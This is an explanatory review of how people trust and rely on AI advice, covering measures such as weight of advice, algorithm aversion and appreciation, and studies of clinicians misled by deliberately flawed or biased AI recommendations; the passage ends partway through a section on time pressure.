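# How Public Expectations and Professional Judgement Shape Trust in and Use of AI Advice

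## What do trust, reliance and over-reliance mean, and how are they measured?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system gives a recommendation, a score or an estimate, and a person makes the final decision. Some hospitals, courts, banks and welfare offices work this way. For example, the software marks a suspicious area on a scan or rates the risk that a borrower will default, and the doctor or loan officer decides what to do. The person can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Psychologists and engineers studied both errors in cockpits, ships and factories well before the current generation of AI, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from that research.

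Pathologists examine stained tissue to estimate, among other things, what share of the cells in view are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts did this for 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate to help them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one of them put a patch at 20 per cent the first time, then saw the AI's estimate of 40 and settled on 30. She could not look up the right answer. A colleague watching her would not know whether she had looked at the tissue again or split the difference, whether she thinks well of the software, or whether 30 is any closer to the truth than 20.

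### Trust, use and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will give good advice. Reliance is what the person does with the advice: following it, adjusting towards it or ignoring it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of the older research, describe how one leads to the other. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, which they call trust; the attitude shapes an intention; and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator who trusts an automatic controller and means to use it may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also interfere. A person can also think little of a system but have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

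Use is distinct from trust and reliance. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define it as the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Someone can switch a system on and then ignore everything it produces, so use does not imply reliance on any particular piece of advice.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament that shows the difference between letting current language models act alone and consulting them. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer by itself, and the humans could only decide beforehand whether to mute it. On others, the humans gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose a final answer. Early in one question, an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the right answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. A muted AI still offered suggestions on the later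 questions, so a team could refuse to let it act alone and still consult it. Doctors, judges and loan officers are mostly in the consulting position, since they see the advice before they decide.

For the two ways in which use goes wrong, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the words misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring or to skewed decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Lee and See give examples of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of what the controllers could have done for them. (Parasuraman and Riley had a further word, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without thinking about the people left to supervise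 it. Abuse can produce both of the other two.)

Disuse can be a reasonable response to false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley identify as a common cause of it. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 9 in 10 tumours and wrongly flag 1 in 10 healthy scans. Among 1,000 scans, 10 of which contain a tumour, it would raise 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. A radiologist who starts dismissing the alarms is right that most are false, but she will eventually dismiss one that marks a real tumour.

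Misuse and disuse describe how a person treats a tool in general, so researchers need other definitions to judge single decisions. Over-reliance is following wrong machine advice when one's own judgement, or a reasonable check, would have been right. Under-reliance is rejecting correct machine advice in favour of one's own wrong judgement. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

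No one can always meet the standard in that last definition. A person with nothing else to go on, advised by a system that is right nine times in ten, does best to follow it every time, and will be wrong one time in ten. Calling those errors over-reliance would blame her for bad luck, which is why the definition of over-reliance includes the condition about one's own judgement or a reasonable check. Lee and See's idea of calibration avoids this problem because it concerns the match between trust and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse.

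Lee and See add that trust should do more than match a system's capability on average. It should also have resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions of the system. If a tool reads common tumours well and rare ones badly, a doctor who trusts it moderately on both will follow it too seldom on the common ones and too often on the rare ones.

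### Automation bias

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who worked with NASA in the 1990s, studied how over-reliance works. They called it automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It leads to commission errors, in which people act on a system's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

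In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate, so the right response to any conflict was to believe the instruments. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

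Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Wrong instructions caused more errors. People followed an average of 3.92 of the six, nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped so much on the 88 events where it worked properly. The participants were students and the task only crudely resembled flying, but in this experiment, removing the aid because of these errors would have lowered overall performance.

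Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, later brought together automation bias and complacency, a drop in attention to monitoring a machine when other tasks compete with it. They found complacency in novices and experts alike. Policy writers use "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies it to any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, without specifying what the person is thinking. Thought processes are hard to verify from outside, because a doctor who checks everything carefully and still agrees with a wrong recommendation leaves the same record as one who never looked.

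Researchers therefore usually count a narrower set of cases. Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations, in which a pathologist abandoned a correct independent assessment for wrong AI guidance. The count covers only commission errors, and the rate was about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% from earlier studies in other medical specialties.

### Why a trust score cannot stand in for reliance

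Asking people how much they trust a system is probably the easiest way to study trust and reliance, but their answers can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In Skitka's study, the aid announced 94% of events and gave correct instructions 94% of the time. Participants who had used it estimated both figures at about 81 or 82%, so in Lee and See's terms they distrusted it. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have predicted under-reliance, yet these participants had followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them.

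Stated reliance partly predicts observed reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of .425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation between reported reliance and actual use of the AI's explanations was weaker, at .26. A trust score may therefore be informative about a group, but it is a poor guide to how an individual doctor will use AI advice on a particular scan.

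Even if trust scores correlated perfectly with reliance, they would show only how often a person follows the AI, not whether she was right to. Raees and Papangelis also point out that people can come to trust a system highly because it agrees with them, even though both may be wrong. Trust is still worth measuring for its own sake, because whether patients believe in a system matters even if it does not predict what their doctor does. Measuring reliance, however, requires observing decisions.

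### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, as with the pathologist's percentage, the usual measure is the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The pathologist began at 20, saw 40 and ended at 30, so her weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 20 and 1 if she had moved to 40. Rosbach and colleagues cite two benchmarks from earlier research. Moving halfway is generally rational when the adviser means well and formed an estimate independently, but people on average move only about 30% of the way. The dispute over algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion is about whether people move further for a machine than for a person. The 50% benchmark makes sense between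 equals, but an adviser who knows much more than the judge deserves more weight.

The formula works poorly in some ordinary situations. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so every case in which the AI confirms the professional's estimate is excluded. If the two are close, small changes can produce large values. For example, a first estimate of 20, advice of 21 and a final answer of 25 give a weight of 5. Values also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it. A pathologist who starts at 20, receives advice of 40 and answers 50 scores 1.5, while one who drops to 10 scores −0.5.

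Many researchers clip such values to 0 or 1. This makes the statistics easier, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that it can hide how far people moved. They discuss an alternative that divides the size of the shift by the sum of two distances, from the final answer to the advice and from the final answer to the first estimate. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether someone moved towards the advice or away from it. If the first estimate is 20 and the advice is 40, a pathologist who moves away from the advice to 10 scores 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, and a colleague who moves towards it to 25 also scores 5 / (15 + 5) = 0.25.

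Rosbach and colleagues avoided the division by using a regression to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. The AI's figure had nearly as much weight as the expert's first estimate. This result calls for some caution because the two estimates were made two weeks apart and people rarely give exactly the same percentage twice, so some of the change would have happened without any AI.

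The larger limitation is that none of these measures takes the true figure into account. A weight of 0.5 is exactly right if the true figure is 30, but the pathologist should have moved further if it is 40 and not at all if it is 20.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Many professional decisions are choices between options, such as whether to biopsy or whether to lend. The simplest measures of reliance in these decisions are rates. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. Both can be calculated without knowing which answer is correct.

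Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates. Both measures require the person to decide alone, see the advice and then decide again.

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

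A perfect record is 100% on both measures. An invented example shows why both are needed. Two doctors each make a series of yes-or-no diagnoses, and each disagrees with the AI in 40 cases. For each doctor, the AI is right in 25 of those cases and the doctor is right in the other 15.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (25 cases) | 20 | 12 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (15 cases) | 5 | 13 |
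| Total switches | 25 | 25 |
| Relative AI reliance | 20/25 = 80% | 12/25 = 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 10/15 = 67% | 2/15 = 13% |
| Net change in right answers | +15 | −1 |

Both doctors switch to the AI's answer in 25 of 40 disagreements. If each also had 60 cases in which they agreed with the AI from the start and kept their diagnosis, both would end up agreeing with it 85% of the time. A hospital that monitored only agreement could not tell the two doctors apart, even though one gained 15 correct diagnoses from the software and the other would have done slightly better without it.

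The net change in right answers also depends on the AI's accuracy. It equals the right answers gained (relative AI reliance times the number of cases where only the AI was right) minus the right answers lost (one minus relative self-reliance, times the number of cases where only the doctor was right). If Doctor A keeps the same habits but uses a worse system, so that the AI is right in 10 of the 40 disagreements and she is right in 30, she gains 8 right answers and loses 10. The software now leaves her with 2 fewer right answers overall, even though her ability to tell good advice from bad has not changed.

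Reported rates of over-reliance also depend on the choice of denominator. Doctor A gave up five right answers because of the AI's advice. Her rate is 33% if we divide by the 15 cases where that could happen. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides by all 40 disagreements, which gives 12.5%. Authors call both figures over-reliance, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which denominator each study uses.

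Experiments show why reliance on correct and incorrect advice should be measured separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed participants similar examples raised relative AI reliance, or acceptance of correct advice, compared with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction. They also lowered relative self-reliance, or resistance to incorrect advice, compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no sign that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect, even though adding them raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

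He, Kuiper and Gadiraju exclude cases where person and system agreed from the start from both measures, because such cases do not clearly signal reliance. This is reasonable, since nobody can see influence where nothing changed, but it means that neither measure counts the error when a doctor and an AI both miss the same tumour. Agreement can also do harm. In the quiz tournament, each team saw suggestions from two AIs, and when one of them repeated the humans' wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%, far above the 3.9% that Gor and colleagues report overall.

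### Why field data are harder to judge

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires a recorded first judgement and a known right answer, both of which an experimenter can arrange. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step procedure and 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise. The studies with the cleanest measurements therefore mostly do not concern professionals.

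Workplace records cover real decisions by real professionals, but they usually contain only the system's recommendation and the final decision. If the recommendation was on screen from the beginning, there was no independent first judgement to record. An analyst can count overrides, which are decisions that depart from the recommendation. But when the decision matches the recommendation, the analyst cannot tell whether the tool changed the professional's mind.

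The right answer is also often unknown, and whether it is known depends on the decision. For example, a court's risk tool might mark 300 defendants as likely to miss their trial and recommend detaining all of them, and the judge might release 100 anyway. If 80 of those 100 come back to court and 20 do not, most of the overrides look right. The other 200 have no outcome to check, because a detained defendant cannot skip a court date. If none of them would have skipped, the tool was right about only 20 of the 300 defendants, or 7%. If all of them would have, it was right about 220, or 73%. No one can tell from the court's records whether the tool is nearly worthless or fairly good, or whether the judge was right to follow it in those 200 cases.

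Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Judges often know things that the model does not, such as that a relative promised to drive the defendant to court, or how the defendant answered a question. This soft information, which professionals pick up from conversation or context, is the best reason to have a human decide at all. But because judges may use it to choose whom to release, researchers can't solve the problem by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score.

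Lenders face the same gap, since they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In medicine, the decision can also change the outcome. A doctor might treat a patient after a warning that she is about to deteriorate, and the patient might then stay well. Her chart would look the same whether the treatment worked or the warning was a false alarm.

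## Do people lean towards machine advice or away from it?

Experiments avoid the gaps in court files and medical charts, but two sets of them appear to conflict on whether people prefer advice from machines or humans. One set found algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when there is good evidence that an algorithm does better. The other found algorithm appreciation, a tendency to give advice more weight because it supposedly comes from an algorithm.

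### Evidence for aversion

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared forecasts based on an expert's judgement (clinical) with forecasts calculated by a formula (statistical). Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were 10% more accurate on average. An expert with useful information that is hard to quantify may still beat a formula, but someone who always prefers the human will usually lose accuracy.

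Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people choose the better forecaster when their pay depends on it. In the first of five experiments, 361 laboratory volunteers played business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how successful each applicant had turned out to be compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Before the paid round, a quarter of the volunteers watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned how each student had done. Another quarter made 15 forecasts themselves and got the same feedback, another quarter did both, and the rest went straight to the paid round. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would set their bonus for ten new applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's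 actual percentile.

The model's forecasts of student success had a correlation of .53 with the real outcomes, against .16 for the human forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who hadn't. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model forecast more accurately than the human. Yet the people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model.

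Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, used a different task, which was to rank US states by their number of departing air passengers. Human errors here were nearly twice as large as the model's, and watching the model still made people less likely to choose it. (In the smaller experiment, the effect was no longer statistically clear when the researchers counted only people who had seen the model win.)

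The word "aversion" overstates what many of these people did. In the larger online experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Of those who had not seen the model perform, 63% chose it. Seeing it perform, errors included, reduced that share to 55%, which was still a majority.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its output. They told 288 volunteers that a model's predictions of school pupils' maths results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among volunteers who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged ones, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and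 73% among those who could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. Those who could adjust every forecast moved it by only 4.71 percentiles on average. The two groups that could change the model's forecasts were more accurate and earned more than the group that could not.

### Evidence for appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its six experiments mainly measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move their own estimates towards the advice they receive. Lay people moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They did so for a visual estimate and for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction, even though they didn't know how the algorithm worked. Professionals who regularly make forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay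 people did, which made them less accurate.

Part of the conflict arises because the teams measured different things. For example, someone might guess that a song will reach number 60 in the charts and then see advice that it will reach number 40. If she thinks the advice comes from a person, she moves to 54, giving the advice a weight of 0.3, but if she thinks it comes from an algorithm, she moves to 51, a weight of 0.45. She shows algorithm appreciation, yet both of her final answers are closer to her own guess than to the advice. If an experimenter made her choose between her guesses and the algorithm's for a whole list of songs, she might well keep her own and count as averse. Logg and colleagues found that people gave too little weight to advice in general, even though they favoured the algorithm's.

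This does not fully resolve the conflict. In the last of the 2015 experiments, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so their own judgement was not an option. Seeing the model make mistakes still made them less likely to choose it.

### Why a machine's mistake can cost more trust than a person's

In the early 2000s, the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect automation to be nearly perfect. If so, a machine's mistake will stand out because it contradicts what they expected, and it will lower their trust more than the same mistake by a person, since they already expect people to make mistakes. They may also expect the machine to repeat the mistake. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated human forecasters better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and that belief is a reason to forgive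 a person sooner.

Dietvorst and colleagues measured such expectations in the larger airline experiment. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states (61%) exactly right. It ranked 6 (12%) exactly right. Those who watched it perform lowered their estimate to about 15, still more than twice the actual number.

These figures only partly support the explanation. An expected success rate of 61% is far too high, but it is not close to perfect. People also overestimated themselves, expecting to forecast 16.7 states exactly when the real figure was 2.2. After making some forecasts and seeing the results, they halved this estimate to 8.4, but their general confidence in their own forecasts barely changed. People who watched the model also halved their estimate of its exact hits, but their confidence in the model fell. Disappointment alone therefore cannot explain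 why people lost more confidence in the model than in themselves.

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn had earlier suggested that people accept that algorithms will err but believe a human could get everything right. The 2015 data count against this idea. In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, people thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, even in the groups that tended to choose the human.

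### What changes which way people lean

The best-supported of the proposed explanations is whether people have seen the machine make errors, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned who saw them. In the first experiment, people who had not watched the model were more confident in it than in themselves, by 3.04 to 2.70 on a five-point scale. Those who had watched it rated their confidence in it at 2.49 and in themselves at 2.60. Seeing the machine's record for the first time could therefore turn some people's appreciation into aversion.

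But people sometimes reject a model without seeing it make errors, and seeing errors doesn't always put them off. In the 2018 follow-up, the volunteers had only read the model's average error, and two thirds of those with the all-or-nothing choice still turned it down. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes people who kept using an AI that made obvious mistakes. The researchers asked 144 online participants to name the objects in 15 distorted images, first alone and then with an AI's answer. One group had an ordinary AI. The other had an AI trained to do well on images that people find hard, which left more of its mistakes on images that people find easy. Both AIs were wrong on 26.7% of the images. With the AI's answers, people in the first group got 24.7% wrong and people in the second got 14.6% wrong.

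This second group gained so much from the AI that obvious mistakes cannot have put them off it. One likely reason for the difference from the 2015 experiments is that these people could reject a single bad answer and still accept the next one, whereas Dietvorst's volunteers mostly had to commit to one forecaster for a whole round.

A second proposal is that people accept algorithms for objective tasks and resist them for tasks that seem personal. The same concern appears in patients' resistance to medical AI. The 2015 participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each case individually and spotting exceptions in the student task, but not in the airline task. Yet seeing the model err reduced its use in both tasks, and Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even in forecasts of romantic attraction. The kind of task seems to affect people's beliefs about machines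 more reliably than their use of machine advice.

It matters more whether people are comparing the machine with themselves or with someone else. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. In the 2015 experiments, people were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, although this compares two separate experiments. They also judged strangers more strictly than themselves. Watching another person's forecasts lowered confidence in that person from 3.11 to 2.79, which is not much less than the fall in confidence in the model, from 3.30 to 2.86, among people who watched it. When people watched their own errors, their confidence in themselves did not fall significantly in any of the experiments. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore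 be leniency towards oneself.

One of the 2015 experiments shows that self-confidence can affect how often people use a model, even when their confidence in the model barely changes. People felt surer of themselves when a forecast counted as correct within 20 percentiles than when the payment rule was stricter. Their confidence in the model was about the same, but they chose it less often. A doctor reading a scan similarly chooses between the AI's answer and her own. A patient choosing between a doctor and a machine isn't comparing either with his own judgement, so there is no reason to expect patients and doctors to lean the same way.

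Experts mostly lean away from machine advice. The professionals in Logg's study did, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse. In the quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues saw a strong team reject good suggestions too often and a weak team accept bad ones, though only nine teams took part. Experts do not always discount machines, however, and the pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Experts also have good reason to give advice less weight, because their own judgement is better, so doing this is a mistake only if it makes them less accurate.

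The last condition is whether people can change the output. This had a large effect. In a later experiment in the follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the effect hardly depended on how much people could change. People with a little control were more tolerant of the model's errors and more willing to go on using it. A tight limit on adjustments also led to better forecasts in the long run than no limit, which fits older findings that people's adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse.

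Doctors, judges and loan officers can usually depart from a recommendation, so they rarely face the all-or-nothing choice that deterred most of the volunteers. Any aversion to the machine will show in how often they override it. An organisation therefore can't tell from daily use alone whether its staff give a tool's advice enough weight.

### Who took part

Most of this evidence comes from lay volunteers doing tasks that researchers set up. The laboratory groups in the 2015 experiments had average ages between 21 and 24, and the other participants came from an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The volunteers in the follow-up experiment described above had an average age of 22, and Hemmer and colleagues also recruited online. The tasks involved real students and airports, but nobody's admission depended on the answers, and no volunteer had to defend a decision to a patient or an appeal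 court. The main finding of algorithm appreciation comes from such volunteers, as do the measured expectations of machines and the effects of seeing errors and of being able to adjust a forecast. Researchers also simulated the AI in some of these studies, including 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

The results may still describe professionals' instincts, but the consequences of following those instincts will differ. The volunteers who forecast student success had little skill at it, and on average they would have earned more by using the model. A radiologist has years of training, so favouring her own reading to the same degree might do little harm, or might even be right.

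### Is under-reliance the commoner error?

Gor and colleagues cite a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues as finding that under-reliance is more common than over-reliance across human-AI systems. The publication they cite is the paper with the image experiment, not a systematic review. It proposes a way to measure what people and AI gain by working together, and applies it in that experiment and in one on house prices with 101 participants. The measure combines losses from following wrong advice with losses from ignoring right advice, so it cannot show which mistake is more common.

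In discussing earlier research, Hemmer and colleagues say that people with AI help usually perform worse than the AI would alone. This doesn't necessarily show under-reliance. For example, a hypothetical doctor might use an AI that is right on 90 of 100 scans. She rejects 3 of its right answers in favour of her own wrong ones and follows 9 of its 10 wrong answers, including 6 on scans she had first read correctly. She gets 88 right, fewer than the AI's 90, even though she over-relied six times and under-relied only three times.

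Members of the same group published an earlier literature review, *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2021), but its stated aim was to identify factors that influence collaboration. Another review, *Explain To Decide* (2023), emphasises the opposite error, over-reliance on high-performing models by people who cannot tell when the advice is wrong. Neither review provides a count that would support a general claim about which error is more common.

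Gor's study counts both errors, under-reliance and over-reliance, among skilled players using language models. When the players answered first and then saw suggestions, they failed to adopt a correct one in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Over 1,440 decisions, that is roughly 20 missed chances and 10 abandoned right answers. Over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

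The same players erred the other way, towards over-reliance, when they decided whether to let an AI buzz in by itself. They muted it too late in 73% of muting decisions and too early in 18%, though the early decisions were further off, by almost ten questions on average. The exact rates probably won't carry over to a hospital or a bank, because the tournament used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since overtaken, and the organisers chose questions to exploit the weaknesses of both sides.

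Even a perfect count of under-reliance and over-reliance would describe only one group of people using one system. For example, the hypothetical Doctor A under-relied five times and over-relied five times in her 40 disagreements with the AI. With the worse system, the same habits would lead her to under-rely twice and over-rely ten times.

People also may not adjust their reliance to the quality of the system. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had online workers predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay, with a risk score to help them. The workers could not judge how accurate the score was, and they did not adjust their reliance to its performance. If professionals behave the same way, doctors whose hospital replaces a weak system with a strong one would treat the advice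 as they did before, and their errors could shift from over-reliance towards under-reliance.

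## How do clinicians weigh AI recommendations?

Doctors know far more about patients than online workers know about defendants or borrowers, so they should be better at noticing a bad recommendation. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this with doctors who had also studied how AI goes wrong.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to write prompts and evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six fictitious written cases and could choose whether to read advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the advice contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant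 errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Three doctors, who didn't know which group had written each answer, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians who received flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5% for the other group.

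These averages understate the harm on the cases with planted errors, because the flawed group also received good advice on the other three cases. If the physicians in that group did as well as everyone else on those three, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

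Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It shows only that physicians with this much training could still go badly wrong. (In a later trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy.)

### Is this a bias towards machines?

The 2025 trial *Trust or Verify?* was registered as a study of automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from a colleague also misleads doctors. Both groups in the trial received advice from an AI and differed only in whether that advice contained errors. The results therefore show that wrong advice harms diagnosis, but not that it does more harm when it comes from an AI than from a colleague.

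Researchers could settle the dispute by giving a third group the same wrong advice, word for word, but telling them that a colleague had written it. If this group also scored about 73%, the doctors' weakness would be deferring to advice in general. If it scored 80%, some of the harm would come from believing that a machine had written the advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes a model's advice sound more reliable than it is. The review found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers would have to compare advice as models and colleagues typically write it, because giving both the same wording would remove one way in which machines might be more misleading than people.

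The trial also needed a group that worked without advice. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu help explain why by sorting clinical problems into four zones, according to the strengths of the human and the AI. A doctor should usually keep her own answer where she is strong and the AI is weak. Where the AI is strong and she is weak, she is better off deferring to it, even though she may be unable to check its reasoning. If both are strong, they will mostly agree, and a disagreement is a good reason to look again. If both are weak, their agreement gives little assurance that they are right, and she may need another test or a specialist.

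Qazi and colleagues deliberately put errors in the AI's advice on three cases, but they did not measure how well the physicians would have done on those cases alone. Physicians over-relied on the AI if they followed wrong advice on a case they would otherwise have solved, but following it did not worsen the result if they would have missed the diagnosis anyway. The 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given.

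### Wrong advice about images

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in a study of mammograms, which *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

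This gap also comes from comparing right advice with wrong advice, so part of it reflects the help that right suggestions gave. The run of ten correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists trust the tool more than they would an unfamiliar one, though radiologists could come to trust a hospital's tool just as much after months of good performance.

Another study did measure how clinicians performed without AI. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states in 2022 and early 2023, and published the results in *JAMA* in December 2023. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports 457 participants, while AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572. Each participant saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along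 with their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised this to 75.9%, but predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it to 61.7%. Such a model makes errors in a pattern, for example by repeatedly misdiagnosing patients of a certain age. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased in this way. Adding explanations to the biased predictions brought accuracy to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

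The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while the standard one raised it by 2.9. Suppose a hospital's tool behaved like the standard model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. If the same effects applied, the hospital's doctors would be less accurate with the tool than without it once the second group made up more than about a fifth of their patients. The tool's overall accuracy might still look respectable, because good results for the majority would hide the errors for everyone else.

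### What time pressure changes

In an editorial published with Jabbour's study, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably compound errors from automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. In each round, the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

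The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share. One common method of DNA sequencing needs samples with at least 25% tumour cells. If a sample has too few, the test can miss a mutation, and the result may lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

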